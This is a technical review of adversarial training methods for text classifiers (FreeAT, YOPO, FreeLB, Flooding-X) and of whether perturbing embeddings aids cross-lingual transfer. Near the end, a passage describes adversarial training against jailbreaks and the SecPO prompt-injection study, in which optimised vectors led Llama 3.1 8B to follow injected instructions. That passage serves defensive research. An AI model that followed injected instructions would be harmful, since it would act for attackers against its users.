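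**Cross-lingual retrieval** measures whether a sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation. If a search for the German translation of an English sentence covers only German sentences, an encoder can succeed even if English and German lie far apart, as mBERT did when Pires and colleagues shifted the English vectors. A pool that mixes all languages is a harder test because the translation must also be closer than unrelated English sentences, so an encoder does well only if meaning affects the distances between its vectors more than language does.

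**Similarity of parallel sentences** compares the vectors of translations directly. A high value means little by itself, because some encoders give all sentences similar vectors. A better score subtracts the average similarity of unrelated sentences:

$$G = \operatorname{mean}_i \cos(h_i^{a}, h_i^{b}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\cos(h_i^{a}, h_j^{b})$$

Here $h_i^a$ and $h_i^b$ are the vectors of sentence $i$ in languages $a$ and $b$. If translations have an average similarity of 0.95 and unrelated sentences 0.93, $G$ is only 0.02.

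Recent measurements on language models show why no single number is enough. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) used 400,000 sentences available in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B, 98% to 99% of the Portuguese and Spanish sentences were closest to their own language's average vector. A probe they trained on about 200 languages had a macro F1 between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes in six models were over 90% accurate in all layers after the initial embeddings.

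*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) instead reports that language information becomes harder to extract from the middle layers as pretraining continues. The two findings may be partly compatible, since Martins and Dunn also found slightly more overlap in the middle of the network. The results also depend on the method. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same hidden vectors. They often found English when they translated the vectors into words through the model's output layer, but found more of the task's language when they compared the vectors with typical vectors for each language.

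These models generate text and were not fine-tuned on natural language inference, so their results are not direct evidence about CAT. They do suggest that a multilingual model probably still has its language information even when languages overlap in a plot. CAT's representations could still be "more language-invariant" in the sense that translations have moved closer together, but Tan and Joty did not measure that.

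### Cause or by-product

Even if CAT did bring translations closer together, this might be a result of its higher accuracy rather than the cause. The layer just before the output has to separate entailment, contradiction and neutral. As a model gets better at this in Urdu, Urdu pairs should move away from a common Urdu cluster and towards the groups for the three labels, where they would mix with pairs from other languages. Tanti and colleagues saw a shift of this kind when they fine-tuned mBERT on inference. The match between clusters and labels rose from 0.1% to 20.3%, while the match between clusters and languages fell.

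To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change invariance without changing the training text, and change the training text without changing invariance. *Beyond Accuracy* offers a useful model for such experiments. It follows *When Less Language is More* (2025), which removed language-specific components from language models while they solved problems, to test whether language and reasoning are separable. Punglia and colleagues tried edits of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics problems in eleven languages. The edit that helped accuracy most raised it from 62.80% to 65.75%, but it cut the share of answers in the right language from 99.82% to 80.58%, and the share both correct and in the right language from 62.62% to 53.82%. A much narrower edit raised that last share slightly, from 62.62% to 64.22%.

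They also found that switching the worked examples in the prompt to English or Chinese could produce similar accuracy gains without any edit. So the accuracy gain didn't establish that removing language information had improved the model's reasoning. A classifier has no output language that could drift, but any accuracy gain from CAT also needs to be checked for other causes.

A suitable experiment would start from translate-train and CAT, with the same number of steps and several random seeds for each. It would then add two more models:

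| Added model | If invariance causes CAT's advantage | If invariance is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Translate-train, with a loss that pulls translations together | Accuracy rises towards CAT's | Accuracy hardly changes |
| CAT, with a loss that keeps translations as far apart as in the English-only model | Accuracy falls towards translate-train's | CAT keeps most of its advantage |

The main outcome should be accuracy on pairs in different languages and under attack, because translate-train already matches CAT on clean text. Retrieval from a mixed pool and the score $G$ would confirm that each added loss had worked, and newly trained probes would show how much language information remained. The measurements should cover several layers, because the mixing of languages in the last layer may only reflect the labels. They should also include languages absent from fine-tuning, such as Filipino,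 to check whether any invariance extends beyond the training languages.

An added loss can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to language. Two control models could use the same losses on randomly paired sentences instead of translations. If CAT lost as much accuracy with random pairs as with real ones, the drop would not be evidence about invariance. Both explanations could also be partly right, in which case CAT would lose only some of its advantage when the loss kept translations apart.

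## Free gradient-based adversarial training in embedding space

CAT prepares its altered sentences before training, so it doesn't need to run attacks in the training loop. Another way to save computation is to keep the attack in the loop and use more of the gradients it can supply. Each PGD step can produce a gradient for the model's parameters as well as the input, but standard adversarial training uses only the input gradient until the attack ends. FreeAT and YOPO, two methods for image models, use both gradients from the start. FreeLB does the same with a language model's embeddings.

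### Two gradients from one backward computation

Take a layer that multiplies its input vector $a$ by a parameter matrix $W$ to give $h = Wa$. The backward computation arrives at this layer with $u = \partial L/\partial h$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. From $u$ it computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = u\,a^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = W^{\top}u$$

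The optimiser uses $\partial L/\partial W$ to update the layer, and backpropagation uses $\partial L/\partial a$ to compute the gradients for the layer below. At the bottom of the network, $\partial L/\partial a$ is the gradient with respect to the model's input, which is what PGD uses, so one pass gives the gradients for both the attack and the training. With text, even the last multiplication is no extra work, because fine-tuning normally updates the embedding table too, and that already requires the gradient at the embeddings.

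Zhu and colleagues perturb only the embeddings of word fragments and leave alone those that encode position. Each round of their attack is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The image version of PGD moves every pixel by the same amount. Here the whole sentence moves by a total distance of $\alpha$, and the words with the largest gradients move most.

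### FreeAT

Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training, which Zhu and colleagues call FreeAT, repeats each batch $m$ times and divides the number of epochs by $m$. Every pass updates both the parameters and the perturbation $\delta$, and each new batch starts with the $\delta$ from the previous one. On CIFAR-10, raising $m$ from 2 to 8 increased robust accuracy from 33.92% to 46.82% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.45% to 85.96%. Both were slightly lower with $m=10$ than with $m=8$.

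FreeAT matched PGD on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet, a set of over a million larger photographs. On ImageNet, a model trained with two-round PGD scored 64.1% on unaltered images and 36.4% under a 50-round attack, compared with 60.2% and 31.9% for FreeAT with $m=4$. The PGD model took 3.46 times as long to train. A larger network trained with FreeAT scored nearly as well as the PGD model, but took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller FreeAT network.

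Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ is a bigger problem in fine-tuning. Wong and colleagues note that FreeAT's CIFAR-10 runs took over 200 epochs, so even with $m=8$ the model went through the data about 25 times. A three-epoch fine-tuning run would go through the data once with $m=3$, and with $m=8$ it would end before reaching most of the examples.

FreeAT also has what Zhu and colleagues call the "stale gradient" problem. Each pass updates the perturbation to raise the loss and the parameters to lower it, using gradients computed at the old perturbation and old parameters. The new perturbation may therefore no longer be harmful to the new model. PGD avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed until the attack is finished.

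### YOPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, started from the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. If $f_0$ is the first layer and $\eta$ the perturbation, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta L = p\cdot\nabla_\eta f_0(x+\eta)$$

where $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing $p$ takes a pass through the whole network, while the other factor involves only one layer. YOPO-$m$-$n$ computes $p$ once, holds it constant and updates the perturbation $n$ times through the first layer alone. It does this $m$ times, adds up the parameter gradients from the full passes and then updates the model once. The perturbation gets $mn$ updates from only $m$ full passes, though most of them rely on a slightly outdated $p$.

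On CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 reached a robust accuracy of 47.98% in 476 minutes, compared with 47.04% in 2,713 minutes for ten-round PGD. YOPO took about twice as long as ordinary training, which took 233 minutes. FreeAT reached 47.00% in 667 minutes with its official code. Shafahi and colleagues replied that FreeAT reached 48.03% with the same network and batch size when $m$ was 10, so there is little reason to think YOPO makes models more robust than FreeAT does.

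Zhu and colleagues found that YOPO's shortcut has a flaw when the first layer is linear, as in YOPO's original implementation. In that case $\nabla_\eta f_0$ is the same everywhere, and because $p$ is also fixed, the $n$ updates amount to one update that is $n$ times as large. To give YOPO a fairer test on text, they counted everything up to the end of the first Transformer block as the first layer, but the extra updates still didn't help. On RTE, a small English inference task, YOPO scored 87.05% with two or three shallow updates per pass, while FreeLB scored 88.13% without shallow updates.

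### FreeLB

FreeLB borrows YOPO's idea of updating the model only once per batch, but drops the shallow updates. It starts from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ and runs $K$ passes. Each pass adds $1/K$ of its parameter gradient to a running total and uses its input gradient to strengthen the perturbation. After the last pass, FreeLB updates the parameters with the total. The parameters don't change during the attack, so the gradients don't go stale.

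The method approximately minimises an average over the stages of the attack:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\ell_0+\ell_1+\dots+\ell_{K-1}}{K}\right], \qquad \ell_t = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{I}_t} L(f_\theta(X+\delta),y)$$

Here $X$ holds the embeddings of a training sentence, and $\ell_t$ is the highest loss that the attack could reach by stage $t$. The set $\mathcal{I}_t$ contains the perturbations that lie within $\alpha t$ of the starting point $\delta_0$ and are no larger than $\epsilon$. PGD trains only on the final, strongest perturbation, while FreeLB also trains on the weaker ones from earlier steps. This is equivalent to using a batch $K$ times as large ("LB" stands for "large batch").

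The first term of the sum trains the model on random noise rather than an adversarial perturbation, because the permitted distance from $\delta_0$ is zero at $t=0$. Zhu and colleagues used only two passes per update on the four largest GLUE tasks, including MNLI, so half of the gradient came from random noise and half from a single round of attack. A useful control would have kept both passes and made both perturbations random, but they don't report one. Miyato and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations did better than random ones on film reviews, but their models were much smaller and older.

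Dropout, a standard technique for reducing overfitting, creates a further difficulty because it switches off a new random selection of the network's units on each pass. FreeLB would then compute a perturbation against one network and apply it to another. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the same selection, or dropout mask, for all $K$ passes on a batch. The table shows medians over five runs with RoBERTa-large. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and MRPC is a paraphrase task.

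| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.61 | 67.57 | 90.69 |
| PGD | 87.41 | 69.67 | 90.93 |
| FreeLB, new mask each pass | 87.14 | 69.31 | 90.93 |
| FreeLB, same mask | 88.13 | 71.12 | 91.42 |

Without the shared mask, FreeLB did no better than PGD on any of the three tasks. Zhu and colleagues write that they reused masks in all their RoBERTa experiments, but they don't mention the PGD baseline. If PGD had a new mask on each pass, sharing the mask could account for all of FreeLB's advantage here, and averaging over the stages of the attack might add nothing.

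### Updates, passes and batches

Suppose an ordinary fine-tuning run makes 1,000 updates over three epochs. The table shows what each method would need with three rounds of attack, or $m=3$ for FreeAT.

| Training | Updates | Passes | Batches drawn from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PGD-3 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| FreeAT, one epoch | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 333 |
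| FreeAT, three epochs | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| FreeLB-3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

FreeLB makes as many updates as ordinary fine-tuning, so it is step-matched, but it triples the number of passes. CAT changes neither number. FreeLB is "free" only relative to PGD, which needs one more pass per update. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that adversarial training "still takes significant overhead compared with vanilla SGD", meaning ordinary training.

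Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, timed these methods on BERT with five rounds of attack. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, an epoch took 260 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 1,041 with FreeLB and 1,305 with PGD. FreeLB took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning both on SST-2 and on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. PGD took longer than FreeLB by about the length of one ordinary epoch. The difference was 264 seconds on SST-2 and 1,231 on QNLI, where an ordinary epoch took 1,193.

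### Results on GLUE

On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. The RoBERTa figure comes from an ensemble of seven models per task. For BERT-base, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.1% on RTE and from 84.6% to 85.7% on MNLI, while F1 on MRPC fell from 88.9 to 88.1.

The development results are more informative because they cover single models, several random seeds and rival methods. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large five times on each task and report the medians. In the table, the ordinary scores for MNLI, QNLI and QQP (a set of possibly duplicate questions) come from *RoBERTa*, and the other ordinary scores come from their own runs. The scores are correlations multiplied by 100 for CoLA and STS-B, which rates how similar two sentences are, and accuracy for the other tasks.

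| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | PGD | FreeAT | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.53 | 90.02 | 90.61 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.49 | 92.48 | 92.60 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.87 | 94.66 | 94.98 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.56 | 96.44 | 96.10 | 96.79 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 67.57 | 69.67 | 68.80 | 71.12 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.20 | 92.43 | 92.40 | 92.67 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.69 | 90.93 | 90.69 | 91.42 |
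| RTE | 2,500 | 85.61 | 87.41 | 86.69 | 88.13 |

FreeLB has the highest median on all eight tasks, which would be unlikely if it were no better than the others. But the advantage is small. On the three largest tasks it beats PGD by about a tenth of a point, and on MNLI the difference of 0.08 is smaller than the variation between runs. Its gains over ordinary training are largest on CoLA and RTE, where the training sets are small and overfitting is more likely.

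One of the five PGD runs on STS-B failed to converge, and so did one of the five FreeAT runs on RTE. These failures don't show in the medians, but they do in the spread between runs, which was 15 points for FreeAT on RTE against 1.2 for FreeLB. Zhu and colleagues point out that even ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large can be very unstable. PGD and FreeAT each failed in only one of 40 runs, which is too few failures to conclude that FreeLB is more reliable.

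The comparison may also favour FreeLB because all three adversarial methods used the same perturbation step size and number of rounds on each task. Zhu and colleagues list the best settings for each task, and if they chose these by FreeLB's development scores, the other two methods ran with settings tuned for FreeLB.

It is also unclear how long FreeAT trained, because Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they divided its epochs by the number of rounds. *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), the guide to their code, lists FreeAT among the methods included but doesn't say either. If they divided the epochs, FreeAT had only a half or a third of FreeLB's passes, and FreeLB may have won because it used more computation. If they didn't, FreeAT made two or three times as many updates as the other methods and wasn't free. Either way, the experiment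 doesn't show which method is best for a fixed number of passes. Ordinary fine-tuning also had fewer passes than FreeLB, so longer training or a larger batch might give it some of FreeLB's gain.

Results outside GLUE show that gains of this size can easily disappear. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, FreeLB's best development accuracy was 78.81%, compared with 77.56% for Zhu and colleagues' own RoBERTa baseline and 78.43% for the published one. On the test set, the same model scored 71.84%, slightly below the published baseline's 72.1%, while a different FreeLB model scored 72.2%.

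### Stability around a sentence

Zhu and colleagues argue that FreeLB improves accuracy by increasing embedding-space invariance. They measured invariance by $\Delta L_{\max}$, the largest rise in loss within a small distance of a sentence's embeddings, and searched for this maximum with 2,000 rounds of PGD. On RoBERTa models, the search reached almost the same value from 100 random starting points, so it probably comes close to the true maximum. They used only development sentences that all the models classified correctly, and set the permitted distance separately for each sentence so that the FreeLB model never made an error within it. The table gives medians in units of $10^{-4}$.

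| Training | RTE, largest rise | MRPC, largest rise | CoLA, largest rise | CoLA, loss before perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.1 | 102 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| PGD | 4.7 | 57 | 128.2 | 436.1 |
| FreeLB | 3.0 | 36 | 1.4 | 7.2 |

FreeLB has the smallest median rise in loss on every task, even when the PGD model is used to set the distances. On CoLA, PGD's median rise of 128.2 is about twenty times that of ordinary training, but the PGD model's loss was already high before any perturbation. A loss of $436.1\times10^{-4}$ means the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 96%, whereas the ordinary model gave it about 99.95%. The ordinary model's loss is so close to zero that even a large relative change is tiny in absolute terms. Dividing the median rise by the median loss gives about 117% for ordinary training, 29% for PGD and 19% for FreeLB, so by this rough measure PGD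 also made the model more stable.

The medians don't show how much the loss rose for the most vulnerable sentences. On CoLA, the standard deviation of the rise in loss was 13,118 for ordinary training, 1,300 for PGD and 1,392 for FreeLB, in the same units. So for a few sentences the loss rose thousands of times more than the median, and PGD reduced the spread about as much as FreeLB did.

The link between stability and accuracy is also weaker than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They call the stability results consistent with development scores, and on RTE and CoLA the most stable model was the most accurate. But on MRPC the ordinary model scored 91.67% and the FreeLB model 91.17%, although FreeLB had cut the median rise by almost two-thirds.

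None of these measurements is relevant to language invariance. RoBERTa is an English model. Even in a multilingual model, a sentence and its Hindi translation will usually have different word fragments, in a different number and order, so no small perturbation turns one into the other.

The measure doesn't guarantee protection against changed words, either, because replacing a word can move its vector much further than $\epsilon$ allows. Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text because it can move embeddings in ways that no edit can, but that would be true only without a limit on the size of the perturbation. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for text classifiers, notes that researchers often attribute the limited success of such methods to this gap between embedding perturbations and real adversarial text.

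### Flooding-X

Liu and colleagues try to make a model robust without any adversarial examples. Their method builds on Flooding, an existing technique against overfitting that stops the training loss from falling to zero. It replaces the loss $J$ with

$$\tilde J(\theta) = |J(\theta)-b| + b$$

where $b$ is a small positive number, the flood level. While the loss is above $b$, training proceeds as usual. When the loss falls below $b$, the gradient changes sign and the next update pushes the loss back up.

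Liu and colleagues explain why this might help by combining one downward and one upward update. With learning rate $\eta$ and parameter gradient $g$, the two nearly cancel and leave

$$\theta_{n+1}\approx\theta_{n-1}-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla_\theta\|g(\theta_{n-1})\|^2$$

The remaining movement makes the gradient smaller, so the model drifts towards a region where the loss is flat. The derivation shows flatness with respect to the parameters, but resisting an attack requires flatness with respect to the input. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work linking the two, and they show that adding random noise to the embeddings changes their model's loss less than it changes the other models' losses.

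Flooding is sensitive to $b$, so choosing it normally requires a search over many values. Flooding-X narrows the search by looking for the training loss at which the model begins to overfit, which it finds by comparing the gradients from examples with different labels in different batches. If the gradients point in similar directions, an update for one batch also helps the others, but if they start to conflict, the model is probably memorising individual batches. The paper's definition treats negative agreement between gradients as a sign of overfitting, but a figure caption treats positive agreement as the sign.

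Liu and colleagues tested the models with the word-substitution attack TextFooler. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | Flooding | Flooding-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 24.5 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 40.5 |
| AG News, news topics | 20.5 | 37.2 | 32.3 | 38.8 | 42.4 |
| SST-2 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 23.3 | 24.8 | 27.9 |
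| MRPC | 6.4 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 15.9 | 19.9 |

Flooding-X did best on every dataset except QNLI, where PGD was ahead by 0.2 points, and its clean accuracy was at least as high as that of ordinary fine-tuning on all of them. FreeLB and PGD gave only modest protection on most datasets, and PGD beat FreeLB on three of the five. FreeLB's greater stability in embedding space therefore did not reliably lead to greater robustness against attacks with real words.

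The claim that Flooding-X takes no extra training time is less well supported. An epoch on SST-2 took 272 seconds with plain Flooding, only 12 more than ordinary fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues give no time for Flooding-X, which also has to compare gradients. For plain Flooding, they searched over flood levels in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result. The timing covers one run with the level already chosen, so the search is extra computation that the step count leaves out, like CAT's translations.

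Flooding could also raise the robustness figures without making the model better at understanding altered sentences. TextFooler queries the model to decide which words to replace, and Flooding changes how confident the model's predictions are, which could make that search harder. Testing the flooded model on adversarial examples built against another model would help rule this out.

Two papers from 2025 continue work on robustness without adversarial examples. *IM-BERT* changes the architecture and fine-tunes on clean data only. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* removes principal components, the directions in which representations vary most, and uses PGD, FreeLB and Flooding-X as baselines.

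### Cheaper adversarial fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

FreeLB is still used for text classifiers, though its training time deters some developers. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) runs it with three rounds as a standard baseline. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition entry for a task on separating logical form from content. With a base-size encoder, the team's system had a ranking score of 57.53 whether it used FreeLB or a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The team dropped FreeLB for the large encoder because it would have multiplied the training time.

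Some newer methods save computation in other ways. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) combines a single round of attack on the embeddings with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of parameters and freezes the rest. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) perturbs the internal vectors of classifiers built from large language models. It computes the attack on a smaller surrogate made from the relevant parts of the model, and trains 0.0118% as many parameters as the full model has. This cuts the arithmetic per step by an average of 29.6% compared with full adversarial fine-tuning, but reduces robustness moderately. For comparison, replacing three-round PGD with FreeLB removes one pass in four.

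For large generative models, the aim of adversarial training has mostly shifted from accuracy to security, and the standard for what counts as efficient has shifted too. Defenders want these models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers, but searching for such prompts during training takes a great deal of compute. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which runs PGD on the prompt's embeddings and adds a second loss to keep the model useful on ordinary requests. (This literature also abbreviates the method to CAT, but it is unrelated to code-mixing.) It takes less compute than searching for real prompts, but it still needs several passes per update. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving more weight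 to the hardest examples, which leaves the embedding attack and the compute it needs unchanged.

Adversarial training in embedding space doesn't always improve security. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing. One experiment added ten adjustable vectors to each training example and optimised them for five or ten rounds to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the injected instruction. The model was then trained to prefer the safe response. Across six versions of this method, later attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed examples with no attack optimised during training. The extra passes therefore didn't improve security here, but all six versions used the same model and preference-training method, so other combinations might do better.

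## Perturbing English training data to improve accuracy in other languages

FreeLB and similar methods perturb the embeddings of English text to improve a classifier's accuracy in English. Huang and colleagues argue that such training should also improve accuracy in languages for which the classifier has no labelled data. Unlike CAT, their methods need no translations or text in other languages. If they are right, embedding-space invariance helps transfer between languages, even though it is not necessarily connected with language invariance.

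### Failed transfer as an adversarial example

An encoder turns "this is a cat" into one vector per word, and does the same with the French "ceci est un chat". Call these two sets of vectors $E_{en}$ and $E_{fr}$, and their difference $\delta = E_{fr} - E_{en}$. Multilingual encoders give words with similar meanings similar vectors, so the difference $\delta_i$ for each word $i$ should be small. If a classifier $f$ gets the English sentence right and the French one wrong, then

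$$f(E_{en}+\delta)\neq f(E_{en}), \qquad \|\delta_i\| \text{ small for every } i$$

The change from English vectors to French ones has the form of an adversarial example, though nobody designed it. Adversarial training, the usual defence, should still work. If the classifier gives the correct answer everywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of the English vectors, and the French vectors lie within that distance, it will also classify the French sentence correctly.

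The classifier's predictions for the two sentences could become the same while the encoder's representations still differed by language. But the argument assumes that translations have similar representations, and that their words match up one to one in the same order.

### Distance and word order

Huang and colleagues tried perturbation limits from 0.001 to 1 for each number in a vector and chose between them by accuracy on English validation data. They did not measure how far apart translations are. Their procedure can find a limit that does no harm in English, but it can't show whether that limit is large enough to reach the French vectors. A very large limit would also cause problems, because the region around a sentence would include sentences with other labels.

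The region covered by perturbing English data may not reach far enough to include other languages, since Pires and colleagues found that English and German occupy separate regions in mBERT. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *A Simple and Effective Method to Improve Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning* that robust training with English synonyms covers only an area close to the English cluster.

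It is also unclear where the noise enters the network. The paper's formulas add it to the encoder's output, but the text refers to "input embeddings". The guide to the code, uclanlp's *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Text Classification with Robust Training*, doesn't clarify this because the released code covers only the synonym method.

The assumption about word order is false for many sentences. "The black cat" is "le chat noir" in French, so subtracting the vectors word by word compares "black" with "chat" (cat). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume equal word order to keep the explanation simple. As a preliminary check, they made copies of the PAWS-X training data in which they swapped neighbouring words with a probability of 0.1, then trained mBERT on them. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 76.5% in Japanese, from 74.2% to 76.7% in Korean and from 79.1% to 80.7% in Chinese, while English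 accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.0%.

The paper reports that average accuracy barely changed, from 83.4% to 83.5%, but its scores for the seven languages average 84.0%. It also reports that accuracy fell in German, Spanish and French, but it fell only in Spanish and rose slightly in the other two. So the swaps helped more than the paper suggests. But PAWS-X is an awkward dataset for this test because its creators made many of the non-paraphrases by scrambling words. Swapping two more words could turn a paraphrase into a non-paraphrase without changing its label.

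Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation with Adversarial Training for Cross-Lingual NLI*, used a less random method to test word order on XNLI. They trained a text generator to rearrange English sentences into German word order, then added 20,000 rearranged examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. The average accuracy of XLM-R base fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.8%. But when they also perturbed the embeddings with three rounds of PGD, adding the rearranged examples raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.7%. Unfamiliar word order therefore seems to be part of the problem, and perturbing the embeddings alone doesn't deal with it.

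### Adversarial, random and synonym training

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of making mBERT robust around English sentences. The first is adversarial training, and the other two come from randomised smoothing, a defence that replaces a classifier $f$ with one that predicts the label $f$ would most often give to noisy versions of the input:

$$g(E) = \arg\max_c\; P_\delta\big(f(E+\delta)=c\big)$$

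To approximate $g$, Huang and colleagues trained the classifier on noisy inputs. In the random-noise version, they added a new perturbation at each step, drawn uniformly from within the limit. In the synonym version, they made several copies of each example and randomly replaced words using a list of English synonyms. In their example, a restaurant review, "beautiful" becomes "pretty" and "great" becomes "good".

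They trained each model on English data with ten random seeds. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary | Adversarial | Random noise | Synonym copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, all 7 languages | 83.4 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| PAWS-X, Korean | 74.2 | 75.3 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| XNLI, all 15 languages | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| XNLI, English | 82.3 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 57.7 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 60.9 |
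| XNLI, Thai | 53.0 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 55.7 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 50.0 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 51.1 |

All three methods helped on PAWS-X. On XNLI, adversarial training left the average unchanged because gains in ten languages cancelled out losses in five. The largest losses were in Thai and Swahili, the two languages in which ordinary mBERT was already weakest. Random noise also did the most harm in those two languages. Only the synonym copies helped in every language except English.

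The ten seeds matter because results can vary considerably even with ordinary training. *XTREME* (2020), a multilingual benchmark whose training scripts Huang and colleagues used, reported 69.6% for mBERT in Korean on PAWS-X. Their ordinary runs averaged 74.2%, a difference larger than the gain from any of the three methods. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization* attributes such instability to the shape of the error surface, saying that English training tends to end at a point where small changes in the parameters considerably change the error in other languages.

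Huang and colleagues suggest that replacing words with synonyms worked better on XNLI because real neighbouring words mark out the right region more accurately than a ball of uniform size. The altered copies may also have made mBERT rely less on the lexical-overlap shortcut, because random replacements can replace a word shared by the premise and hypothesis with two different ones. Accuracy might well then fall in English and rise on translated test sets, as it did here. Back-translation may have helped Artetxe and colleagues' models in the same way.

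English substitutes also account for much of the gain from a method that mixes languages. In *Self-Augmentation Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) used mBERT itself to generate English, French, German and Spanish substitutes for each word, then blended the vectors of the original and substitute words in random proportions. On PAWS-X, English substitutes alone raised average accuracy in other languages from 81.6% to 83.4%, almost three-quarters of the gain from using all four languages, which raised it to 84.1%.

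### Worst-case and average-case noise

Huang and colleagues expected adversarial training to suit transfer less well than random noise, because the differences between languages were not designed to fool a classifier. A rough calculation compares how much the two kinds of perturbation affect the loss. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient at a word's vector. If each of the vector's $d$ numbers can move by at most $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about $\epsilon\sum_j|g_j|$. Uniform random noise within the same limits is equally likely to raise or lower the loss, typically by about $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2/3}$. If all entries of $g$ are about the same size, the worst perturbation changes the loss about $\sqrt{3d}$ times as much as typical random noise, which is 48 times for mBERT's vectors of 768 numbers.

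Adversarial training therefore prepares the classifier for shifts in a direction that a translation is very unlikely to take, which may reduce its accuracy. Uniform random noise doesn't resemble language differences either, because it has no preferred direction. Pires and colleagues' shift from English to German vectors suggests that a large part of the difference between languages lies in a consistent direction. A more realistic perturbation might move English vectors along this average difference, which a developer could estimate from unlabelled text, but Huang and colleagues did not try this.

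Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether adversarial noise works better than random noise. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* cites studies in which the two helped about equally. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a clear advantage for adversarial noise in *Leveraging Adversarial Training in Self-Learning for Cross-Lingual Text Classification*. They fine-tuned mBERT on 1,000 English news documents with four topic labels, then tested it in seven other languages. Average accuracy was 74.2% with ordinary training, 73.5% with random noise and 79.5% with adversarial noise from a single round of attack on the embeddings, which gave the best results in every language.

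Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. With only 1,000 training documents, a model overfits easily, so a strong regulariser helps more than it would with MNLI's 392,000 examples. FreeLB also helped most on small datasets. Dong and colleagues tuned their settings on validation data in each target language, whereas Huang and colleagues used only English. Large perturbations may also do less harm in topic classification than in inference, where a single word such as "not" can change the label. Finally, Dong and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and their Russian score fell from 76.6% to 66.9% with random noise, which suggests that individual results may be unstable.

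They also ran a test close to CAT's purpose, using bilingual dictionaries to replace between 32% and 52% of the words in the English test documents, depending on the language. Across the seven mixed versions, accuracy averaged 86.0% with ordinary training, 87.4% with random noise and 90.1% with adversarial noise. On unaltered English, the ordinary model scored 93.0% and the adversarial one 94.4%, so mixing lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by about 7 points and the adversarial model's by about 4. Perturbing English embeddings can therefore make a classifier more robust to mixed text without any mixed training data, at least on an easy task with randomly mixed words.

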